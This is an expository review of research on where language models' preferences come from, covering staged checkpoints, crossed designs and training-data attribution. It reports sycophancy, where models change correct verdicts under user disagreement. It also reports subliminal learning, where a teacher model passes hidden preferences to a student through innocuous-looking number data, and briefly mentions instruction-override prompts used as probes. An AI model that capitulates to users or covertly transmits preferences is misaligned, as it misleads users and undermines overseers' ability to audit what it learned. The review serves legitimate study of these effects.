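Most lineages were already sycophantic before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction data during mid-training, a late part of pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, by contrast, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base model to released model was 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

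Which questions a model gave way on was much less settled before post-training. Huang and Cai measured how far pressure moved the model on each of 240 scenarios, and tested how well the pattern at an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the released model. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern added nothing to a prediction based on the checkpoint's answers without pressure, and 1 means a perfect prediction. The median base model scored 0.03. SFT checkpoints in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and DPO checkpoints between 0.78 and 0.97.

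Two models trained from the same base can therefore be sycophantic on quite different questions. In the peanut scenario, disagreement raised Hermes 3's probability of changing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own instruction-tuned model, built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, the probability rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. A model can thus become sycophantic on a given question at a different stage of training than it does on average.

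### Why the findings about SFT and DPO differ

In the *Value Drifts* experiments, SFT caused most of the change and preference optimisation usually caused little. In Olmo 3, SFT and DPO both caused large changes. In the sycophancy study, DPO usually completed a pattern that SFT had begun. These findings are compatible because the studies used different data and measured different things.

DPO changes a model in whatever respects the better answers differ from the worse ones. In UltraFeedback the two answers seldom take different stances on immigration, so training on it changes the model's stance little. The preference data for Olmo 3 seem to have favoured complying with requests, and the values test was very sensitive to refusals. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If DPO makes a model more sycophantic on half the scenarios and less on the other half, its average sycophancy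 can stay the same.

SFT and DPO also differ in how much they shift existing preferences. Liu and colleagues used SFT to train eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then trained each one further. With a second round of SFT, every version became evenly balanced at some point between 40% and 60% Democratic answers in the training data. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones reached the middle only when a clear majority of the training answers favored the other party.

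The training objectives may explain the difference between SFT and DPO. SFT on an even mixture of answers pulls the model's probabilities towards an even split. In a balanced DPO dataset, half the pairs favour each party, so their effects largely cancel and the original lean remains. Whether DPO "changes values" therefore depends on how one-sided the pairs are and how strongly the model leaned beforehand.

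Further evidence for the importance of SFT comes from a commercial system. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On a range of safety tests, the results were very similar to those of the production models. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families. The comparison also doesn't separate the contribution of SFT from that of pretraining.

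Sun and colleagues saw only small changes during RL, but that finding may not generalise either. Huang and Cai found that Olmo 2 32B acquired most of its final pattern of sycophancy during RL with automatically checkable rewards, so this kind of RL can change other behaviour too.

### What can mislead an investigator

Base models are difficult to compare with assistants. When Liu and colleagues gave three base models multiple-choice survey questions, each picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Much of the change in their answers during SFT came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions, but anyone who treated the answers as political opinions would have seen a large change of opinion.

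The same problem could affect other comparisons less obviously. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of conflicts between social roles, Olmo 2 favoured benevolence in 37% of family conflicts as a base model, 64% after supervised fine-tuning and 83% in its final form. Some of the rise from 37% to 64% may reflect a better grasp of the task rather than a stronger preference for benevolence.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adapting the prompt. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question for base models, and Huang and Cai labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" in plain text. Huang and Cai also asked questions with known answers and flagged the checkpoints that failed them. Early checkpoints failed these questions in Olmo 3's official chat format, so the researchers could see the model's mid-training jump in sycophancy only with the plain labels.

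Judge models create a different difficulty, because one label can cover two behaviours. GPT-4o's labels in the *Value Drifts* study were fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and found 92% agreement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in about 93% of 25,000 cases. But GPT-4o labelled both refusals and balanced answers as neutral, so some of the 0.38 drift towards neutrality after training on WildChat could be a drift towards refusing, as with Olmo's values.

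The format of a question can shift a model's answers by more than the differences an investigator wants to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people in different countries.

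They also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model ranked countries when it was forced to favour one over another, but when they added the option "No preference", it chose that every time. The forced choices may still reveal a slight lean, but they don't show that the model would express it when allowed to decline.

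Measurement noise can hide real differences between models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares 12 models on survey questions about culture. In 42% of the valid combinations of model and question, this noise was larger than the differences between models.

Using identical wording at every checkpoint doesn't fully solve this, because training can change how a model reacts to the wording. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on d′, a measure of how well a model's answers tell two kinds of case apart. Six of the declines were statistically significant, but three of them disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the prompt or moved the question. For Olmo 2, a fall of 0.32 became a rise of 0.18. A drift is more convincing if it keeps its direction across several wordings. The main effect in Liu and colleagues' study,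 that models exaggerated the imbalance of opinions in their training data, held across different prompt templates and random seeds.

### When a preference appears and what caused it

Even a reliable drift shows only when a preference became visible. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example involving memory rather than values. The study tested whether Olmo 2 7B could recall information from earlier in its prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, and after SFT it failed 58 times. But a probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's internal activity, already had an accuracy of 0.787 on the base model, which rose to 0.953 after SFT. SFT may have helped the model use information it already held, and the researchers say their comparison "does not establish which stage formed the underlying representation".

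A preference could develop in the same way. Pretraining might give a model a disposition that nobody can measure until SFT teaches it to answer questions, and the drift would then appear during SFT. Huang and Cai found some evidence of a hidden disposition like this. The internal activity of the Olmo 3 32B base model helped predict where the released models would give way, even after controlling for the base model's behaviour.

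The names of the stages can also be misleading. Olmo 3's jump in sycophancy happened before post-training, so a study that began with the base model would count it as part of the starting state. But the jump coincided with the introduction of instruction data, which most people would associate with post-training. Moving from one stage to the next usually changes the data, the objective and the length of training all at once. Huang and Cai say they can locate a change but not isolate its cause. To isolate the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving different base models the same training, or by removing some of the SFT data and training again.

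## Swapping the starting model and the later training

Researchers can test whether the starting model matters by giving two base models the same training, and whether later experience matters by training copies of one base model in two different ways. A crossed design tests both by combining every base model with every kind of training. With language models this mainly takes computing power, but nobody can arrange it for people. The closest human comparison may be migrants, who grow up in one country and then live in another.

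### Reading a crossed design

Suppose a developer has two base models, A and B, and two sets of fine-tuning answers, one frank about the faults in people's work and the other gentle. She fine-tunes each base model on each set and measures how often each of the four fine-tuned models gives frank feedback.

| Base model | Frank answers | Gentle answers | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
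| B | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Effect of the start | 40 points | 30 points | |

Changing the starting model has an average effect of 35 points, and changing the later training has an average effect of 15. Switching the training from gentle to frank answers changes model A by 20 points and model B by 10. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10 points. The two effects of changing the starting model, 40 and 30 points, also differ by 10.

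Average effects can mislead when the interaction is large. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), a chemistry paper that uses the same design, calls one factor's effect larger only if the gap between the two average effects exceeds the size of the interaction. Here the gap is 20 points and the interaction is 10, so the starting model's effect counts as larger. Both of its effects in the table are also larger than both effects of the later training. In the earlier example about answering in French, the average effects are 50 and 40 points, a gap of 10, and the interaction is 80, so neither effect counts as larger.

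Each combination also needs several training runs, because results vary with the random seed. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points. With one run per combination, each average effect has a standard error of 5 points, but the interaction has a standard error of 10, because it adds the noise from all four models without averaging it. An interaction of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The developer would need four runs per combination, sixteen in all, to halve the interaction's standard error.

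### Cognitive biases and the base model

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a crossed design to study 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. Many of these biases distort preferences. For example, a model might favour a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent.

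They measured each bias with pairs of prompts. To test for anchoring, for example, one prompt asks how much of something the model would allocate, while the other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

The base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had fine-tuned it on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds, for twelve runs. They then treated each trained model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked whether the points were closer together when models shared a base or when they shared instruction data.

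One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group, its score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains very little. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Only the first was significantly better than chance. A more detailed comparison, based on 6,000 separate scenarios, gave 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data, and both were significant.

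Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. It was the stronger of the two influences they compared, but both effects were small. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer than models with different bases, and sharing instruction data made them about 4% closer. The biases were also hard to reproduce. Averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions. Some of that mismatch may have arisen because the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

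The choice of instruction data also mattered more for OLMo than for T5. When the researchers plotted the main directions in which the models differed, the choice of dataset separated some of the OLMo models but hardly affected the T5 models.

Both base models are old, and they differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text. The effect attributed to pretraining could therefore come from any of the differences between OLMo and T5, and an experiment with two base models can't show which. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so T5 and LoRA can't fully explain it. But all the instruction datasets were general-purpose, and none was designed to create or remove cognitive biases. A dataset written for that purpose might have had a much larger effect.

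### "Freedom" and "love"

The experiments in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* bear more directly on values. The researchers gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word). One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

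To see how long such differences last, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They tracked how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about relationships, such as "family" and "love". In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

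Switching to a preference dataset with no overlap had little effect on the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but adding more data narrowed it. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and a reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a penalty designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few without the penalty.

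The Llama and Gemma models in these experiments had already been through their makers' instruction tuning, which could have caused the difference. The researchers therefore checked the versions that had only been pretrained, and found the same pattern in the probabilities those versions gave to the words.

This complicates crossed designs that include RL, because a base model can influence the assistant through the reward as well as through the KL penalty. If a developer swaps the assistant's base and the reward model's base together, the measured effect of the starting model will include the effect of a different reward. Using the same reward model for every assistant avoids this.

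In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations. The test described situations such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star out of five. The model chose among replies such as "amazing" and "not amazing", and the researchers used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, to the friend's feelings and to how the speaker comes across.

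The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model had a more lasting influence than the dataset or the method. Murthy and colleagues had expected the two datasets to have different effects, with UltraFeedback favouring informativeness and HH-RLHF favouring the social side. But both datasets usually caused little drift in the *Value Drifts* experiments, so the base model may have had the larger effect partly because these datasets tend to change a model little.

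### What a second round of training leaves behind

Base models can differ in many ways at once, so Liu and colleagues created their own starting models. These were the eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, which differed only in their mixture of Republican and Democratic training answers. The researchers combined each version with each of eleven mixtures for the last stage of training, making 121 combinations, and repeated this for five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is a form of RL that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the rest.

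A second round of SFT erased the starting lean, DPO kept more of it, and combining DPO and GRPO generally kept the most. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the eleven Llama versions, five versions of Qwen 3 8B and eight of OLMo 2 7B never became balanced, whatever mixture the researchers used in the last stage. When GRPO came before DPO, the numbers were three for Llama, seven for Qwen and none for OLMo. Whether later training could undo a lean therefore depended on the combination of base model, method and order.

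A likely reason these leans survived is that GRPO learns from differences in reward between sampled answers. A model that picks the Republican option every time gets the same reward every time, so there is no difference to learn from. The researchers had set GRPO's KL penalty to zero, so the penalty can't have preserved the leans.

Some models ended up with similar political leans after very different histories. Liu and colleagues halved the change that the last training stage had made to each model's weights, then measured the flip rate, which is the share of answers matching the model's preferred party that switched to the other party's answer. Among models that finished Democratic after two stages, the flip rate was 59% if the first stage had made them Republican and 1% if they had been Democratic all along. For the reversed models, the rate was 94% when the last stage was DPO and 38%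 when it was SFT.

This is partly expected, because halving the last update partly returns a model to its earlier state. The test also requires a copy of the model from before that update. In another test, which needed only the finished models, the researchers fine-tuned each one on 40 examples of the opposing party's answers. Among models with three stages of training, this flipped 83% of answers in those that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but 28% in those that had started and finished Democratic. The difference was smaller among two-stage models, at 37% against 26%.

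Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers grouped the models. They counted any model as Democratic if more than 60% of its partisan answers were Democratic, so the reversed models may have had weaker leans to begin with. But prompts that told a model to ignore its instructions and give the opposing answer did not reveal the same weakness. In the two-stage group, these prompts flipped 2% of answers in reversed models and 14% in models that had been Democratic throughout. An auditor who tested only answers and prompts would have judged the reversed models more stable and had no warning of how easily further training could change them.

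### When the same training has different effects

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards, which should teach a model nothing, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributed Qwen's gains largely to memorised test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them and Llama for 3.8%. Other researchers explain Qwen's gains differently. Whichever explanation is right, someone who had tested only Qwen would have credited the rewards with an improvement that depended on what the model had already learned.

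Two models can respond differently to RL because they produce different answers during training. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes still differed. These experiments measured mathematical ability, but preferences can also depend on how the starting model and the later training interact.

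The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains their basic experiment. A prompt gives a "teacher" model an obsession with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal, even though the sequences contain no references to cats.

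Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and they gave a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can convey. Suppose both start with weights w, and the teacher acquires its preference through a small change d, giving it weights w + d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJd. How far this step goes in the direction of d depends on

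dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text at all, even lists of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the student starts from different weights, J is different and so is the gap it has to close, and there is no reason to expect the step to line up with d.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside the models. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they cancelled the student's shift, more than half of the new preference disappeared. Different models represent cats with different directions, which would explain why the numbers affect a student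 from another family so much less.

A shared starting model isn't strictly necessary, however. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small Pythia teachers and students that shared their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control student to name its teacher's favourite animal, and by how much in those runs.

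| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

This design crosses two factors within pretraining, and their interaction is large. The increase when the models share both factors is more than four times the sum of the increases when they share each factor alone. But when students learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of written numbers, identical models no longer had a consistent advantage.

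Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights had the same ones, and had to retrain those models. Anyone using other people's models in a crossed design should check that the initial weights differ.

The contrast between families also appears in larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a version of Qwen 2.5 7B prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student with the same base, trained on these sequences, named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same sequences, named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

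Liu and colleagues' distillation results are consistent with this. They used pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers with opposing leans on questions that divide people by party, education or religion. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and smaller models learned from the answers. On average, the opposing teachers' leans differed by 62.8 percentage points. Their students' leans differed by 5.6 points when built on OLMo 2 1B, 3.6 on Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 on Qwen 3 1.7B. None of the students had the same base model as the teachers, so the work on subliminal learning would predict small effects. Belonging to the Llama family did not clearly increase the transfer, since the OLMo students showed the largest gap.

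A dataset can still pass on preferences after its opinions are removed, and its effect depends on which model learns from it. This can distort a crossed design. If base model A or a close relative wrote one of the datasets, A may absorb preferences from it that base model B does not. An investigator should find out which model wrote the training answers before interpreting an interaction between base model and dataset.

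### Why "mostly pretraining" depends on the comparison

The developer who measured frank feedback might want to summarise her table as percentages. The usual way is to divide up the variance, which measures how much the four models differ from their average of 52.5%. The starting model shifts each result up or down by 17.5 points, the later training by 7.5 and the interaction between them by 2.5. Squaring these gives 306, 56 and 6, so the starting model accounts for 83% of the variance, the training for 15% and the interaction for 2%.

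Now suppose she uses more extreme training sets, one very frank and the other very gentle. Model A gives frank feedback 95% of the time after the frank set and 35% after the gentle set, and model B does so 55% and 5% of the time. The choice of training set now makes an average difference of 55 points. The choice of starting model still makes an average difference of 35 points, but its share of the variance has fallen from 83% to 29%.

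Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, depends on the population in the same way. If every child in a town has the same diet and health care, genes will account for most of the variation in height. If some children go hungry, genes will account for less of it, even if the genes themselves are the same. Heritability can also be low for a trait that depends heavily on genes. Nearly everyone's genes produce ten fingers, so most of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents.

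Studies of language models disagree in a similar way. Itzhak and colleagues combined very different base models with general-purpose instruction data and found that the base model mattered more than the data. Liu and colleagues used training sets that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic and found that a second round of SFT could overcome any starting lean. When they compared how much Llama, Qwen and OLMo exaggerated the imbalance in their training data, the training path made more difference than the base model.

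Older research shows a similar split. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pretraining tended to persist after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data didn't contain them. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) studied text classifiers, including one that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, and found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in bias. Both findings can hold because a bias can survive fine-tuning on data without it, while differences between fine-tuning datasets still explain most of the differences between models.

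Anyone who claims that a preference comes "mostly from pretraining" should therefore name the base models and kinds of training compared, and give the effects in points as well as shares of the variance. The claim is about differences between models, not how the preference arose in any one of them. In the developer's first table, the starting model accounts for 83% of the variance, but that doesn't mean pretraining produced 83% of model A's tendency to be frank.

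## Scoring individual training examples

A crossed design can show that a dataset changed a preference, but not which of its examples were responsible. A developer could leave out one example, train again and compare the two models, but testing 100,000 examples this way would take 100,000 training runs. Training data attribution methods score each example by estimating its effect without those runs, and the developer can read the examples that score highest.

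### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find data points with an unusual effect on a fitted model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The derivation starts from L(θ), the average loss over n training examples for a model with weights θ, and assumes that training finds the weights θ* that minimize this loss.

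First, give example k a small extra weight ε:

minimise L(θ) + ε × ℓₖ(θ)

Here ℓₖ is the loss on example k. Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes example k.

Next, find how far the optimum moves. The gradient is zero at an optimum, so the new weights must satisfy

∇L(θ) + ε × ∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0

The extra term pushes the weights away from θ*, and they settle where the slope of L cancels the push. How quickly that slope changes as the weights move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L. For a small ε, H times the shift must equal −ε∇ℓₖ, which gives

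shift in the weights ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*)

The inverse Hessian makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is flat, because the weights have to move further there before the slope cancels the push.

Finally, multiply the shift by the gradient of the behaviour f. This can be any smooth function of the weights, such as the log odds of a neutral answer about immigration over a partisan one. With ε = −1/n, the estimated effect of removing example k is

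change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*)

Suppose five people rate an answer 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a model with a single weight θ learns to predict the rating. If the loss on each rating is ½(θ − rating)², the best θ is the average, 0.6. The gradient for a rating of 1 is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, the Hessian is 1, and the behaviour is θ itself. For removing a 1, the formula therefore gives an estimated change of −0.4/5 = −0.08. The actual change is −0.10, because the remaining ratings, 1, 1, 0 and 0, average 0.5.

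The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all five ratings, although only four remain. With 500 ratings in the same proportions, the error would be 0.2%.

Errors are much larger for groups of examples. The scores of the three 1s add up to −0.24, but removing all three would lower the average to zero, a change of −0.60. If many examples produce the same preference, each can have a small score because the others would still produce it if that one were removed. This is the overdetermination problem from the first section, with thousands of examples.

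### No credit for the starting state

The formula has no term for the initial weights. Its derivation assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it from any starting weights. Min and colleagues list strong convexity, which guarantees a single lowest point, among the standard assumptions.

If the assumption holds, the omission is correct. A learner that trains on the five ratings until it converges will predict 0.6 whether it began at 0 or at 1, so its final prediction doesn't depend on its seed. But an influence function can't measure how much of a preference came from the seed, because the method assumes that none of it did.

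Language models don't meet the assumption, because their developers usually stop training before it converges and the loss has many low points. The starting point therefore affects where training ends. Some of the political leans described in the previous section survived every mixture of later training data that the researchers tried.

To see what goes wrong, suppose that in the ratings example each training step moves θ 10% of the way towards the average, and training stops after ten steps. The final value is then about 0.35 × the starting value + 0.65 × 0.6. The table compares two learners and shows what happens if one of the 1s is missing from every step.

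| Starting value | Final value with all five ratings | Actual effect of removing a 1 | Influence function at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | −0.108 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.74 | −0.022 | −0.08 |

The rating affects the learner that began at 0 about five times as much as the other, whose starting value already agreed with the rating. Putting each learner's actual final value into the formula, as investigators do in practice, gives estimates of −0.12 and −0.05. The second estimate is more than twice the true effect.

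In a neural network the Hessian often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a small constant to its diagonal. The resulting influence estimate is closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model than to that of retraining from scratch. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that practical influence calculations often approximate something other than retraining without the example.

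The missing term can easily mislead a developer who scores only the fine-tuning data. Some example will always rank first, even if the base model already had the preference and fine-tuning didn't change it. It therefore makes sense to compare checkpoints first, then score only examples from a stage where the preference changed.

### Following the training path

Other methods drop the assumption of a single optimum and follow the steps that training actually took. When an example appears in a batch of b examples at step t, it changes the weights by −(η/b)∇ℓₖ, where η is the learning rate. Later steps then shrink or amplify that change. The formula that Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse has this form for removing the example from step t:

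change in f ≈ (η/b) × ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ × [(I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1})] × ∇ℓₖ(θ_t)

The last gradient is the example's push at step t, the product in brackets shows how later steps changed that push, and ∇f converts the result into a change in behaviour. For the ratings, each factor in the brackets is 0.9, so a push in the first of ten steps shrinks to 39% of its size. The effects of a rating of 1 over all ten steps add up to −0.099 for the learner that began at 0 and −0.021 for the one that began at 1, both close to the true values.

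This method can also assign credit to the starting weights. The effect of a small change in those weights is the product of the factors from every step, which is 0.35 in this example. This works only for small changes, so it can't predict what a different base model would have done.

Calculating the whole product for a large network takes a lot of computation. TracIn, an early method, leaves the product out. It takes the dot product of the example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient at several checkpoints, then adds the results. The sum is a rough version of the path kernel described earlier. It measures the example's effect when the network trained on it, but not whether later training undid that effect.

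*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which keeps a simplified version of the product. SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). It can account for the learning-rate schedule and for when an example appeared, which matters when comparing early examples with late ones.

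*MAGIC* (2025) is the most exact of these methods. It differentiates through the entire training run to find how a small change in each example's weight would affect the behaviour. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much compute as the training itself, and a single calculation predicts the effect of removing any set of examples, almost perfectly in published tests.

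MAGIC needs a separate forward and backward pass through training for each behaviour. Scoring examples separately for each of fifty questions about immigration would take fifty passes, but scoring them for the average over all fifty would take only one. The prediction also applies to a single model, with fixed starting weights and data order. To study the seed, an investigator could apply the method to two base models trained on the same examples and see which examples affected one more than the other.

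Following the training path also introduces errors. Deng and colleagues found that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, whereas most language models are trained with AdamW. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B at the lowest of three learning rates, accounting for AdamW raised the scores' correlation with the true effects of removing examples, from 0.33 to 0.67. The errors grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining, so scores for examples from early pretraining are probably the least reliable.

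### Fitting the calculation to a large model

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with billions of weights. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's block of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a block of about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 34 million in total.

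EK-FAC made the Hessian practical to approximate, but the investigator still had to compute a gradient for every training document. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining text and studied a small number of outputs.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which removed that restriction for an 8-billion-parameter model. It searched all 365 million passages in a corpus of over 160 billion tokens. For each passage, TrackStar calculates the gradient and scales down the entries for weights whose gradients are usually large, so that a few of them don't dominate. It then compresses the gradient into 65,536 numbers by random projection, corrects for curvature, and rescales the result to length 1. The passage's score is the dot product of this result with one calculated in the same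 way for the model's output.

Investigators can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for new questions, which makes the method practical. Rescaling stops passages with unusually large gradients from appearing near the top for almost every question. But it also makes the score a cosine similarity between −1 and 1, which no longer estimates how much the behaviour would change. A TrackStar score of 0.08 therefore doesn't mean the same as the 0.08 in the ratings example, and an investigator can't add up such scores to find pretraining's share of a preference.

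Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on factual statements, such as the country where Carleton College is located. Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. But one extra training step on a TrackStar passage raised the finished model's probability of giving the correct answer more than a step on a keyword-search passage did. Some of TrackStar's passages didn't state the fact but strengthened the model's expectations about common names or the type of fact. By the same logic, a document could make a model more neutral about immigration without mentioning immigration.

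Preferences may resemble style more than facts, since preferences and style can both come from many passages that each contribute a little. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues trained a small model on literary texts and traced its writing back to them. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of the model to make a generated text more likely and another copy to make it less likely, then looks for training passages whose loss differs most between the copies.

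One extra training step on DABGO's ten highest-ranked passages changed the probability of the generated text by an average of 355%, compared with 56% for TrackStar and 50% for random passages. Berdoz and colleagues ran TrackStar without its correction for features shared by similar questions, as Chang and colleagues had done for open-ended text. The comparison also counted increases and decreases alike, and DABGO ignores whether a passage makes the text more or less likely. Anyone tracing a preference would need to know whether a passage strengthened or weakened it, because a passage that weakened the preference could otherwise rank as one of its sources.

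### From documents to regions of a corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, but averages over many similar documents can be more stable. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used such averages to map the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3 7B. They sorted web documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forum pages about social life. They then scored about 5.7 million documents with TrackStar and averaged the scores in each category.

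*Capability Provenance in Language Models* did this for four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. According to the study's project page, SocialIQA's profile across the 576 categories correlated at no more than 0.22 with any of the others, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Knowledge of social science therefore seems to depend on much the same kinds of text as knowledge of science and technology, while social reasoning seems to depend on different kinds.

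The highest-scoring category for SocialIQA was literature in the format of customer support, which consisted of short texts with a lot of dialogue. It scored 16 standard deviations above the average category on that test, but below average on the other three.

Matlin and colleagues checked the map using unlearning, which here meant training a small set of added weights to make the model forget chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared forgetting the highest-scoring documents with forgetting random ones. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the high-scoring documents.

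| Test | Median extra loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| MMLU science and technology | 0.20 points |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points |

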